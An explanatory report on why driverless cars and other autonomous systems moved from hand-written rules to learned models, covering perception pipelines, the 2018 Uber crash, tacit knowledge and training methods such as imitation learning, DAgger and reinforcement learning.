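# Learned functions in autonomous systems: why they replaced hand-written rules, and why public safety raises the question of explanation

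## Autonomous systems, their functions and learned models

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person approving each action. Driverless taxis are the familiar example, but some drones, robots and weapons also qualify. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, which brought it to 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). In California alone, its cars completed about 51,000 driverless rides a day that month, according to the regulator's data in Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

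Official definitions of autonomy differ. The British defence laboratory Dstl, in *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), links autonomy to artificial intelligence. It describes an autonomous system as one that determines its own course of action and, unlike a merely automated system, can respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. The definition in Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* does not depend on the kind of software used. A vehicle travels autonomously if equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. A Tesla in its supervised self-driving mode illustrates the difference. It steers without anyone approving each turn, but it is not autonomous under the Act because a driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over.

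Autonomy is often clearer when considered one function at a time. A function is a single task within an autonomous system, such as detecting pedestrians or choosing a path, and a machine can perform some functions alone while leaving others to people. *Algorithmic fog of war*, an article by Kwik and van Engers on military AI and the law of armed conflict, applies this view to weapons. It borrows a scheme with five areas of work: movement, self-maintenance, communication with other machines or people, analysis of battlefield information, and force, which covers finding and attacking targets. A drone that flies itself but waits for a person to release the weapon is autonomous in movement but not in force. The article also quotes the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which defines an autonomous weapon by force alone, as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention.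 The areas still affect one another, since the same perception software may be used to steer around a building and to recognise a target.

### One second of driving

A driverless car is moving along a city street at 50 km/h, or just under 14 metres per second, when a pedestrian steps out ahead from between two parked vans. The car's response depends on four functions, which engineers traditionally built as separate programs and ran in sequence. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the sequence as follows.

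Perception, the first function, turns raw sensor readings into a description of the scene that gives each object's type, position and speed, and shows which parts of the road are free. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes what each of the three types of sensor on Waymo's cars contributes. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, gives the three-dimensional shape of the scene. Cameras pick up the colour of a traffic light and the words on a sign. Radar tracks velocity and still works in heavy rain or fog. For the street above, perception's output might include "pedestrian, 25 metres ahead, moving left at walking pace". Another process compares the readings with a map to work out the car's own position.

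Prediction forecasts where everything on that list will be over the next several seconds. The pedestrian may keep walking, or stop and step back.

Planning then produces a trajectory, meaning a path and the speed at each point along it, that avoids the places where other road users are likely to be and does not jolt the passengers. Here it might slow the car and leave more room on one side. Control converts the trajectory into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. By then the scene has changed, so the sequence runs again on new sensor readings, many times a second.

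An error in one stage of this chain carries into the later ones. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test vehicle running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was crossing the road outside a crosswalk, according to the US accident investigator's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019). IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that radar detected the woman, whose surname was Herzberg, about six seconds before the impact, and lidar soon after. But the software could label an object a pedestrian only if it was near a crosswalk, and for the next five seconds the label switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Herzberg was walking across the car's path, but when the system labelled her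 a vehicle or a bicycle, it forecast that she would travel along the neighbouring lane in the car's direction, which left a planner using that forecast with no collision to avoid.

Many newer systems no longer have four separate programs. An end-to-end model is a single learned model that goes from sensor data to a trajectory or control command. Tesla moved to this design in 2024, when, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, one neural network replaced the whole chain from camera input to steering and braking, along with thousands of lines of hand-written code. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the term "end-to-end" overloaded, and applies it to systems that keep plenty of internal structure but whose parts are trained together to improve the final driving. Waymo's design is somewhere in between. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous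 Driving* (2025), the company has replaced many small modules, such as separate ones for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights, with fewer, larger models that still output explicit objects and forecasts, and a separate layer checks each trajectory. Perception, prediction, planning and control are therefore best read as names for tasks, which may not correspond to separate parts of a system, and a pure end-to-end model may contain nothing that corresponds to the word "pedestrian".

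### A hand-written rule and a learned model

Some of this work fits into a rule that a person can write down. A real example comes from UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), which governs systems that keep a car in its lane on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. It fixes how close the car may come to the vehicle in front:

minimum distance = speed × minimum time gap

The regulation lists time gaps by speed in a short table. At 50 km/h, or 13.89 metres per second, the gap is 1.5 seconds and the minimum distance is 20.8 metres. At 60 km/h, the gap is 1.6 seconds and the distance is 26.7 metres. The regulation prescribes linear interpolation between listed speeds, so at 45 km/h the gap is 1.45 seconds and the distance is about 18 metres. Below 2 metres per second, the minimum distance is 2 metres.

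A programmer can turn a table of minimum following distances at different speeds into a few lines of code that slow the car when the measured distance falls below the minimum. Anyone with a calculator can work out what the code should do at any speed and check that it does. If a car follows too closely, an investigator knows that the fault must lie in the measurement, the code, the brakes or the number in the table.

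A learned model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers fitted to data. The same braking decision shows the difference. Around 50 km/h, the rule amounts to "slow down when 1.5 × speed − distance is greater than zero". People chose the 1.5. Suppose instead that an engineer has ten thousand recordings of careful drivers, each giving the speed, the distance to the car ahead, and whether the driver braked. The engineer writes down only the general form:

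brake when *a* × speed − *b* × distance + *c* is greater than zero

A computer starts with arbitrary values for *a*, *b* and *c* and adjusts them little by little until the formula's answers match the drivers' behaviour as often as possible. The three numbers are the model's parameters, the recordings are its training data, and the adjusting is training. Copying examples is only one way to train. Once training ends, the program does much the same arithmetic as the rule, but nobody chose its numbers. If the time gap comes out at, say, 1.9 seconds, the only reason is that this figure fits the recordings.

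This tiny model is still readable, since *a* divided by *b* is a time gap and *c* divided by *b* is a fixed safety margin in metres. Larger models are harder to read, and the functions that matter most need large models. The distance rule works only once the system has established that there is "a vehicle in front in the same lane", and no formula of that kind can find a vehicle, let alone a pedestrian, in a camera image.

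For that job developers mostly use a neural network, which combines many small formulas like the one above. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds up the results, and applies a simple non-linear step, such as replacing any negative total with zero. The outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next. Without the non-linear step, the whole network would reduce to a single weighted sum, however many layers it had. In a pedestrian detector, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels, the output is a score for "pedestrian", and there can be millions of parameters. The training data are images labelled with the correct answer. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) traces the idea to the perceptron, a trainable pattern recogniser that Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957. It dates the turning point for image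 recognition to 2012, when a network called AlexNet did far better than all earlier methods on a standard set of labelled pictures.

With so many parameters, we can no longer understand the function by reading their values, as we could with *a*, *b* and *c*. Kwik and van Engers contrast large networks with rule-based programs. The designers of a rule-based program chose its rules deliberately, so the reason for a given output is clear, whereas no single unit in a large network determines the output.

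Developers judge a learned model largely by testing it on examples it was not trained on. A network with enough parameters can score well on its training data by storing the answers, so engineers hold back separate test data and measure performance on that. Dstl compares testing on the training data to giving a student the exam paper together with the correct answers. It adds that the test data must still be related to the training data, because otherwise the test is like giving an art history exam to someone who studied French. A good test score is thus evidence about performance in conditions like those in the test data. If a detector finds nearly every pedestrian in test data from sunny streets, that is very little evidence of how well it would find them in snow.

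Dstl also points out that training data partly express what developers require of the model. A pedestrian detector, for example, is given labelled pictures instead of a definition of a pedestrian. Dstl warns that an algorithm will not display the intended behaviour unless the data do. That is slightly too strong, since networks handle many cases that fall between their examples. But if none of the pictures show someone pushing a bicycle across a dark road, the developer has no written rule to cover that case and can only hope the network handles it.

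### Who bears the risk

Engineers who work on dangerous machinery count harm to bystanders as well as to users. The National Academies define harm to include injury to "other affected members of the public", and on roads this group is large. It includes people who did not order the ride, such as Herzberg or a cyclist in the lane next to a driverless taxi. Hubbard found that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger, and on those miles everyone the car could hurt is outside it.

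The same people stand to gain if the cars crash less than human drivers do. Waymo estimates that at least 841 people avoided injuries across 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Even if that estimate is correct, it does not mean that the public has consented to the cars. Governments decide on the public's behalf, and they have begun to do so jointly. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, which require the cars to drive at least as well as a competent human (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

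In war, the people who never agreed to the use of an autonomous system include civilians, a category defined by law. In a conflict between states, according to the ICRC's *Civilian person*, a civilian is anyone who neither belongs to the armed forces nor takes part in a *levée en masse*, a spontaneous rising of inhabitants against an invader. In a conflict within a state, civilians are those who belong neither to the state's forces nor to an organised armed group. *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* adds that civilians lose their protection for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting, and that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Because status depends on membership and conduct, and can change within minutes while the person looks the same, a camera cannot pick out a civilian by shape as it can a pedestrian.

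### The claim and how to test it

Kwik and van Engers open their article with a widely held view. Data-driven algorithms made it possible to automate functions that "would previously have been extremely challenging to program", but as these algorithms take on riskier functions that involve the safety of civilians, people have raised concerns about the lack of explainability and interpretability that often comes with machine learning. Both terms refer loosely to whether people can find out why a system did what it did. Kwik and van Engers later argue that weapons with fully opaque AI could violate international law.

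The statement about programming is a claim about engineering history and can be checked against the record. The statement about concern describes a worry but does not establish a requirement, and someone can share the worry while doubting that a machine must be explainable to be safe. Waymo, for example, warns that pure end-to-end models risk "black box failures", in which it is hard to understand how the system reached a decision. Part of its remedy is a separate layer that tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. This layer, which Waymo describes as itself AI-based, can stop a bad plan without anyone knowing why the model produced it. The worry justifies a requirement only if explanations of these models can be obtained, identify the real causes, and contribute something to safety that testing and independent checks do not.

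This report first explains why these functions were hard to program by hand, how training produces them, and what happens to the specification when examples replace rules. It then distinguishes the senses of "explanation", which is necessary for a fair test of the argument from safety and of the evidence on whether explanations identify real causes. Roads, aviation and war are then covered separately, because a crash investigator, a pilot and a military commander need different things from an explanation and are subject to different rules.

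## What makes a function hard to program by hand

A function is hard to program when people can recognize a correct result but cannot write instructions that reliably produce one. This differs from being hard to compute, which means that the instructions exist but take too much time or memory to run. Pedestrian detection is hard to program, but a car's computer can run a trained detector many times a second. Perfect chess is easy to program but hard to compute. A short program can follow every line of play to the end of the game, but no computer could finish running it.

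*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, illustrates the difference with an imaginary robot taxi whose whole program is one table. Each row gives a possible history of camera images and the right action to take next. A single low-resolution camera produces about 27 megabytes a second, so the number of rows needed for an hour's driving would be roughly 250 billion digits long. The number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits. The chapter adds that even when a table is small enough to store, its designer "still has no guidance" on what to put in it. Mathematics provided that guidance for square roots. Engineers used to look them up in printed tables, and a five-line program for Newton's method now computes them. Nobody has found a program of five lines, or even five thousand, that can replace the table for recognizing a person.

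### Three reasons to use learning

*Algorithmic fog of war* gives three reasons, taken from Russell and Norvig, for using machine learning. Designers may be unable to anticipate every situation, they may be unable to anticipate every change, or they may not know how to program the task.

Roads present an endless variety of situations. The design of the Uber system that crashed in Tempe did not account for even a common one, jaywalking, according to investigators quoted in Streetsblog (2019). Uber made extensive changes to the system afterwards, according to Fortune (2019). People cross roads away from crosswalks every day, and any programmer who thought of this could have added the case. The crash is therefore better evidence that lists of situations have gaps than that some situations are impossible to foresee. A set of training examples can have the same gap as a list of rules.

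Hand-written rules can also go out of date as the world changes. A programmer who wrote a pedestrian detector in 2015 would have had little reason to include people on rented electric scooters, who stand upright like pedestrians and move as fast as cyclists. In war, an enemy who works out a rule will change tactics to try to get around it. A learned model is just as fixed as a hand-written rule unless it keeps learning in use, but engineers can retrain it on new examples without having to work out what a scooter rider looks like in general.

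The remaining reason, not knowing how to program the task, matters most for perception. More foresight would not remove it.

### Knowing how without being able to say how

According to Abu-Mostafa (1995), writing a program for a job "almost invariably demands a thorough understanding" of the job and its solution. But people perform many tasks without that understanding. Norvig, the textbook's co-author, has said that he recognises his friends and family but "couldn't, for the life of me, write down how to do it". He knows how to train a computer to do it, though, by showing it examples.

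In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) called this kind of knowledge tacit. He wrote that we can pick out a familiar face among a million but usually cannot tell how. Universities teach students to identify rocks, plants and diseases in practical classes because a description is not enough, and the students have to discover the characteristic look for themselves. Someone who has learned a driving manual by heart still has to practise at the wheel.

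Polanyi's experimental evidence came from two psychologists, Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people a series of nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The participants soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but when questioned they could not identify them. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the result for years and then confirmed it in 1960. The participants could not state the rule, but it was short enough that Lazarus and McCleary, who had chosen the syllables, could have written it on an index card. A person's inability to state a rule therefore does not show that no short rule exists.

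People also cannot say how they balance, but engineers could program balance anyway, because mechanics describes it. Polanyi explains that a cyclist who starts to tip must steer towards the tilt, along a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of tilt. With the physical constant included, a rider doing 5 metres per second who tips by about 6 degrees needs a curve with a radius of roughly 25 metres. Polanyi's point is that knowing this formula does not help a person learn to ride. A computer, however, can measure the tilt, calculate the radius and turn the handlebars. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) notes that many advanced robots of the time, including the humanoid and dog-like machines of the American company Boston Dynamics, did not use machine learning.

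Tacit knowledge makes a function hard to program by hand only if nobody has found another way to write it, for example from physics or by exhaustive calculation. Nobody has found one for recognizing faces or pedestrians.

The lawyer Yavar Bathaee (2018) also uses the bicycle example in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, comparing the rider to a trained neural network, whose knowledge usually cannot be reduced to a set of instructions either. *Algorithmic fog of war* instead applies the comparison to the programmer, who may find it easier to coach a machine than to instruct it. If Bathaee is right, coaching gets the machine to perform the task but does not help people explain how the task is done.

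### A pedestrian detector made of rules

Suppose a programmer tries anyway. Assume that the car's sensors have already picked out each object and measured it. A first attempt might be:

pedestrian if height is more than 1.5 × width, and height is between 1 and 2.1 metres, and speed is between 0.3 and 3 metres per second

This describes a person walking in the open quite well. The table below shows some ordinary street scenes that defeat it.

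| Scene | Why the rule fails | Obvious repair | What the repair gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wheelchair user seen from the side | Too wide for the height | Accept wider objects that have wheels | Shopping trolleys and wheeled bins become pedestrians |
| A person half hidden by a parked car | Only half a metre of head and shoulders is visible | Accept short objects that appear above a car | So do roof boxes, and headrests seen through a window |
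| A person waiting at the kerb | No movement | Drop the speed condition | Statues and shop mannequins become pedestrians |
| A life-size poster of a person on a slow-moving bus | The poster meets every condition | Reject flat objects | A person carrying a large board disappears behind it |

Repairs also interfere with each other. Removing the speed condition lets the car notice people waiting at the kerb, but the condition can then no longer help to exclude mannequins. Complications can also occur together, as when a wheelchair user is half hidden, at night, in the rain, with a bag on their lap. Ten complications, each either present or absent, make 1,024 combinations, and a repair that works for one complication may fail for two together. Pavlidis, in *Face Recognition and Related Problems*, describes the same pattern in a simple puzzle about which shape does not belong with the others.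 A program's answer differs from the one people give. Better geometry makes the answers agree, but they differ again on a more complex set of shapes.

The programmer cannot fix the rule by making it looser or stricter overall. A looser rule makes the car brake for posters, which annoys passengers and risks a collision from behind, while a stricter rule fails to detect some people.

All this assumed that something had already separated each object from its background and measured it. But a camera provides only brightness values, which change across the whole picture when the sun comes out or the car moves forward a metre. Even simple-sounding conditions such as "has wheels" and "appears above a car" need detectors for wheels and cars, which the programmer would also have to write as rules.

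### Why the surroundings matter

How hard a function is to program also depends on the environment in which a machine performs it. *Intelligent Agents* classifies environments by several properties, and four of them explain much of what makes city streets difficult. All four appear in the scene from the previous section, where a pedestrian steps out between two parked vans.

The street is partly observed, because the vans hide the pedestrian until the last moment and no sensor can show what a driver is thinking. It is uncertain, because tyres burst and traffic never behaves exactly as forecast, so the same action does not always have the same result. It contains many agents, whose behaviour depends partly on what the car does. A pedestrian who sees the car slow down may start to cross, so a rule that treats people as moving obstacles will go wrong. The street is also dynamic, meaning it changes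 while the system is still working out what to do. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 7 metres during half a second of calculation.

The chapter's ratings for three tasks show how chess, long a standard test of machine intelligence, avoids most of this:

| Task | What the system can observe | Other agents | Outcome of an action | Surroundings during calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess with a clock | Everything relevant | Yes | Certain | Only the clock moves |
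| Robot picking parts from a conveyor belt | Only part | No | Uncertain | Change |
| Driving a taxi | Only part | Yes | Uncertain | Change |

The conveyor-belt robot shares three of the taxi's four difficulties, yet factories had such robots long before cities had driverless taxis. The labels don't measure how much variety each task allows. According to the chapter, the designer of a similar robot, which inspects parts on a belt, can assume constant lighting, familiar parts and only two possible actions, accept or reject. The factory's owners have removed the variety that would have made the job hard.

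*Algorithmic fog of war* reports that many autonomous aircraft and underwater vehicles already existed while autonomous land vehicles were proving much harder to develop, which experts mainly attribute to clutter. Aircraft and ships meet few obstacles, whereas a land vehicle has to deal with rough ground, vegetation and far more people and machines. The article calls air and sea environments very simple, which is fair for open water and cruising altitude but less so for a busy harbour. Air traffic controllers also make flying simpler by keeping aircraft apart. Markings, signs and right-of-way rules similarly simplify driving on roads, but battlefields usually lack them. Israel's Guardium, an unmanned ground vehicle, operated autonomously only along the border with Gaza, which was well mapped and changed little.

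One machine can perform easy and hard functions at the same time. An armed drone flies over a dense city as easily as it would elsewhere, but identifying what is on the ground is harder.

### Altitude, missiles, chess and threats

An autopilot that holds an aircraft's altitude is easy to program. An instrument measures the altitude directly, and a rule subtracts it from the target and sets a rate of climb proportional to the difference. If the aircraft is 30 metres too low and the programmer has chosen a factor of 0.1 per second, it climbs at 3 metres per second and levels off as the gap closes. A real autopilot also has to limit the angle of the nose and avoid stalling, but engineers can work out how from aerodynamics.

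According to the ICRC, existing autonomous weapons in 2019 generally used simple, rule-based software, even though intercepting a missile, like detecting a pedestrian, requires a system to find and classify a target. A study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute had counted 49 weapon systems that fitted the ICRC's definition of autonomous. Most such weapons protected ships, bases or territory from incoming projectiles, in places with few civilians. A simple rule can identify a missile approaching a ship because few other things at sea look to a radar like a fast object on that course. Air defence systems have nevertheless shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could stop them, so a function that is easy to program can still be dangerous. The Dutch Advisory Council on International Affairs, which *Algorithmic fog of war* cites, concluded that weapons would need machine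 learning to classify and engage targets that nobody had selected in advance.

Chess shows that a function can be hard to compute without being hard to program. Bathaee contrasts a program that uses a formula written by its programmers to score possible moves with one that derives its own formula from past games. IBM's Deep Blue used the hand-written approach to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but programs that learned have since overtaken that approach. Developers may therefore choose learning because it performs better, even where rules already perform well.

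Judging whether an approaching person is a threat is harder than any of these. *Algorithmic fog of war* gives the example of a civilian who approaches aggressively, where a soldier has to decide by intuition whether the danger is real. Because people cannot spell out that intuition, designers who want to automate such judgements will probably turn to machine learning, according to the article. The case for learning is weaker here than for detecting pedestrians, because learning can replace missing rules only where someone can provide correct answers or some other measure of success. Almost anyone can mark the people in a street photograph, but a recording of someone walking quickly towards a checkpoint does not show what that person intended, and if a soldier fired, nobody may ever find out. The article's other example is judging whether an attack would cause too many civilian casualties,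 which is partly a moral and legal question on which informed people disagree.

### From hand-designed features to learned ones

Computer vision moved from rules to learning gradually, and for years researchers combined the two. People chose which features of a picture to measure, and a simple model learned how much weight to give each one. A well-known pedestrian detector that Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs published in 2005 divided the picture into small square cells and measured how strong the edges in each cell were in each of nine directions. A standing person tends to produce a recognisable pattern of edges, with long upright ones along the sides of the body. A support vector machine then learned to use these measurements to separate pictures with people from pictures without them. Bathaee explains this method with a graph of people's heights and weights. Many lines might separate the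 men from the women, and the method uses the one that leaves the widest gap on either side, because that line is likely to classify new people best.

Neural networks learn the features as well. They were already doing useful work by the 1990s, and in 1995 Abu-Mostafa cited machines that had learned to read handwritten zip codes for the post office. Recognizing objects in ordinary photographs took longer. In 2012, AlexNet won a contest to name the main object in a photograph from a list of 1,000 categories. An answer counted as wrong if the correct name was not among the program's five best guesses. AlexNet was wrong on about 15% of the test pictures, and the next-best entry, which relied on hand-designed features, on about 26%. Learned features had clearly beaten the ones that experts had spent years designing, and later networks soon cut the error rate much further.

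### Did rules only lack funding?

A lecture slide from the National University of Singapore lists saving labour and being unable to put knowledge into words as separate reasons for using learning. Where the reason is labour, more programmers would solve the problem. Companies have spent enormous sums on learning since 2012, and in those cases hand-written rules might have done as well with the same money.

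People can write much of a planner by hand, which partly supports the sceptic. In 2007 six cars with largely hand-written planners completed a course of mock city streets in a race run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, though the organisers had kept pedestrians off the course. Tesla kept thousands of lines of hand-written driving code until 2024, twelve years after AlexNet. Much of what a planner needs is already explicit, since traffic law is written down and the physics of braking is well understood.

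An experiment by Stuart Russell, the textbook's other author, shows which parts of a task are hard to write as explicit instructions. Computerwoche's *Software that learns by doing* describes a programming language in which people write the parts they understand and leave gaps for learning to fill. Russell's example is a set of directions to an airport: drive along surface streets, stopping at stop signs, until you reach a freeway on-ramp, then follow the freeway to the airport exit. A person can follow these directions in an unfamiliar city, but only because they already know how to recognise a stop sign and join fast traffic.

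Lack of funding is a much weaker explanation for the failure of hand-written rules in perception. Pavlidis writes that it took more than forty years to build machines that read written symbols acceptably, although people had designed the symbols to be easy to tell apart. He therefore thought automatic face recognition unlikely, but learned models have since made it routine on phones. Bathaee, citing a standard neural networks textbook, reports that projects to write knowledge about the world into formal rules were largely unsuccessful. By 2012, more effort had also gone into hand-designed features, which had occupied much of the field for years, while AlexNet was the work of three researchers at the University of Toronto. This does not prove that no set of rules for recognising a pedestrian exists, but a larger budget would have paid for more programmers, none of whom could have said how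 they recognise one.

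## How a function is learned from examples and trial

Almost anyone can tell whether a program has recognised a pedestrian, even though nobody can write down how to do it. Training builds a function from such judgements by scoring the program's outputs and adjusting its parameters to improve the score. The main methods differ in the source of the score, which can be a label on a picture, the path a human driver took, preferences inferred from many such paths, or the results of the program's actions in a simulator.

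### Labelled examples

Most perception systems use supervised learning, which needs inputs paired with correct answers. Training tries to make one number as small as possible:

average loss = (1/*N*) × [loss(*f*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + … + loss(*f*(*x*ₙ), *y*ₙ)], with *n* = *N*

Here *x* is an input, *y* is its label, *f*(*x*) is the model's output, and *N* is the number of examples. The loss grows as the output gets further from the label. For a detector that outputs a probability *p* that an object is a pedestrian, a common loss is −ln *p* for real pedestrians and −ln(1 − *p*) for everything else. The loss for a real pedestrian is then 0.01 if *p* is 0.99 and 4.6 if *p* is 0.01.

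Suppose a toy detector measures only *r*, an object's height divided by its width. It computes *w* × *r* + *b* and converts the result *z* to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−*z*). The training data are one pedestrian with *r* = 3 and one car with *r* = 1. Both parameters start at zero, so both objects get a probability of 0.5 and the average loss is 0.69. Calculus gives the slope of the average loss for each parameter, counting *y* as 1 for the pedestrian and 0 for the car:

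slope for *w* = average of (*p* − *y*) × *r* = [(0.5 − 1) × 3 + (0.5 − 0) × 1] / 2 = −0.5

slope for *b* = average of (*p* − *y*) = [(0.5 − 1) + (0.5 − 0)] / 2 = 0

The negative slope means that the loss falls as *w* rises. Gradient descent subtracts from each parameter its slope times a step size that the engineer picks. With a step size of 0.5, *w* rises to 0.25 and *b* stays at zero. The pedestrian's probability goes up to 0.68 and the average loss drops to 0.61.

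The car's probability also went up, to 0.56, which is worse than before. It rises slightly again on the second step, to 0.57, and starts to fall only on the third, as *b* drops further below zero. Training improves the average but can make individual cases worse along the way. In a large data set, this matters for rare cases. If one picture in ten thousand shows a wheelchair user, missing that person with a loss of 4.6 adds less than 0.0005 to the average. Developers therefore collect extra pictures of rare cases or give them more weight.

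Real networks use the same step with millions of parameters. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from the output to find every slope in one pass. Each step uses a small random batch of examples instead of the whole set.

In 2015 Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft trained networks of up to 152 layers on about 1.28 million labelled photographs. They entered a combination of these networks in the contest that AlexNet had won three years earlier, and it failed to name the object within five guesses on 3.57% of the test pictures. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had practised the task, failed on about 5% of a smaller sample.

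Perception in a driverless car has to do more than name one object per picture. Waymo uses a network that combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time and outputs objects, their attributes and other learned numbers that the rest of the system uses. Waymo's description covers the network's design but gives no error rates. The company first trains large "teacher" models that are too big to run in a car. The smaller "student" models that do run in the car then learn partly by reproducing the teachers' outputs.

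### Copying human drivers

In imitation learning, the correct answer is whatever a human driver did next, so nobody has to label the data by hand. The loss measures the distance between the model's trajectory and the driver's, and the rest of the procedure is the same as for a detector.

Developers can therefore collect huge amounts of data. Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) used about 500,000 hours of driving to train models that forecast traffic and plan a path through it. Performance followed a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in computing improved it by roughly the same proportion. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, says the company's customer fleet produces 500 years of driving data a day, according to the trade site Teslarati. That is about 4.4 million hours, nearly nine times Waymo's data set, though Tesla's software keeps only the most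 useful parts.

A system can also learn by imitation the judgements that programmers struggled to write into a planner. Elluswamy's example is judging whether animals on the road mean to cross or stay put. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, he recalls that Tesla found "codifying human values was really difficult".

A model that copies drivers learns nothing directly about safety. *SimWAM* (2026), a paper on an end-to-end driving model, points out that imitation limits learning to demonstrated behaviour and reflects driving quality only indirectly. If the training loss measures only distance from the human driver's path, a path ten centimetres closer to a cyclist is penalised the same as one ten centimetres further away.

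### Why small errors grow

A driving model's mistake changes the images its cameras capture next, whereas a detector's mistake on one photograph has no effect on the next photograph. If the driving model steers slightly too far to the right, the car ends up nearer the kerb than the human drivers usually were, so the recordings contain few examples of what to do from there. The model's next output is less reliable, and the car may drift further.

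Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how bad this can get, using a result that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Let ε be the model's error rate in the situations that the human expert encountered, and let *T* be the number of steps. If each step costs at most 1, then

model's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + *T*² × ε

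A car that chooses an action ten times a second takes 600 steps in a minute. If its model has an error rate of 0.001 and the errors do not compound, it makes 600 × 0.001 = 0.6 errors a minute on average. If they do compound, the bound on the extra loss is 600² × 0.001 = 360. Over half a minute, the average number of isolated errors halves to 0.3, while the bound falls to a quarter of its value, 90.

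Ross and colleagues note that the bound is tight, meaning that some problems reach it. The car gets an average of 360 steps wrong if the model has a 60% chance of an error on the first step, never errs later if it gets that step right, and cannot recover from an error. The model's error rate averaged over the 600 steps of the human's drive is still 0.001, but in 60% of its own drives the car gets all 600 steps wrong. If errors are instead equally likely at every step and recovery is still impossible, the average is about 149.

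In most driving, a car that has drifted 20 centimetres can usually steer back, so the figure of 360 is an upper limit rather than a forecast. But a test on recorded driving can't show how close a model will come to that limit. A model with an error rate of 0.001 on the recordings might make less than one error in a minute on the road, or it might make errors for most of that time.

### Corrections where the model drifts

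Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which collects examples in the situations that the model itself gets into. Developers first train a model on the expert's driving. They then let the model drive while the expert states the right action for each situation it reaches. They add these answers to the data, retrain on everything, and repeat. If the model tends to drift towards the kerb, the data soon contain many examples of steering away from it.

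The error rate that now matters is the one in the model's own situations. If each error adds at most *u* to the cost of the rest of the drive, then

model's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + *u* × *T* × ε

With an error rate of 0.001 and *u* = 10, the extra cost over 600 steps is at most 6, and this bound grows in proportion to the length of the drive. The bound is this low only if the learner can recover from its errors. On a cliff road, a single error can ruin everything that follows, so *u* can be as large as *T*, which makes the bound quadratic in *T* again. Later theory, including *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021), studies how a learner can avoid quadratic growth when it is given a model of how its actions change the situation.

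Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games, including a kart race in which the model steered from the screen image. Letting a half-trained model drift towards the kerb on a public road is dangerous, so developers looked for substitutes. In 2016 Mariusz Bojarski and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA trained a network of about 250,000 parameters to steer from camera images, using some 72 hours of human driving. They mounted extra cameras to the left and right of the central one to capture what a car would see if it had drifted. They paired these images with steering that would bring the car back, so no one had to drive badly to produce the examples.

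Waymo now does something close to DAgger on a much larger scale. A model called the Critic searches the company's driverless trips for poor driving, and Waymo generates better alternatives to use as training data. The cars reached these situations by themselves, as DAgger requires, but a human expert no longer has to supply the corrections.

### Inferring what drivers prefer

Inverse reinforcement learning also starts from human driving, but is meant to recover the preferences behind it. It searches for a scoring rule that gives the paths people chose higher scores than the other paths they could have taken.

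A car coming up behind a cyclist can squeeze past at full speed, slow down and pass with plenty of room, or stay behind. If all three paths have the same score, a common version of the method gives each a probability of one third. If the recorded driver slowed down and passed wide, training raises the score of that path relative to the others. With scores of 0, 2 and 1, the probability of the driver's choice is e² / (e⁰ + e² + e¹), or about 67%. After many such examples, the model can score paths in new scenes. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner of this kind from the company Motional, which learned from 80 hours of expert driving and picks the candidate path that scores as most human-like.

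Unlike plain copying, a score can rank paths that no human drove. But behaviour never fully reveals the preferences behind it. A driver who always leaves cyclists 1.5 metres of room may fear hitting one or being fined, and the two motives lead to different driving where the law sets no distance. Scoring paths by how human-like they are also rewards common bad habits, such as rolling through stop signs.

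### Trial and error in simulation

Reinforcement learning can go beyond human behaviour. The developer defines a reward, such as points for progress and a large penalty for a collision, and the model tries actions and gradually shifts towards those that bring more reward. It has to make many mistakes to learn, so most trials happen in simulators.

One version of the method compares several attempts at the same scene. Suppose four attempts earn 1, 1, 0 and −10 points, the last because the car hit something. The average is −2, so the attempts score +3, +3, +2 and −8 relative to it. Training makes the first three more likely and the collision much less likely. No one has to supply the correct trajectory, but someone still has to decide that a collision scores −10, and a model trained with a different number may drive differently.

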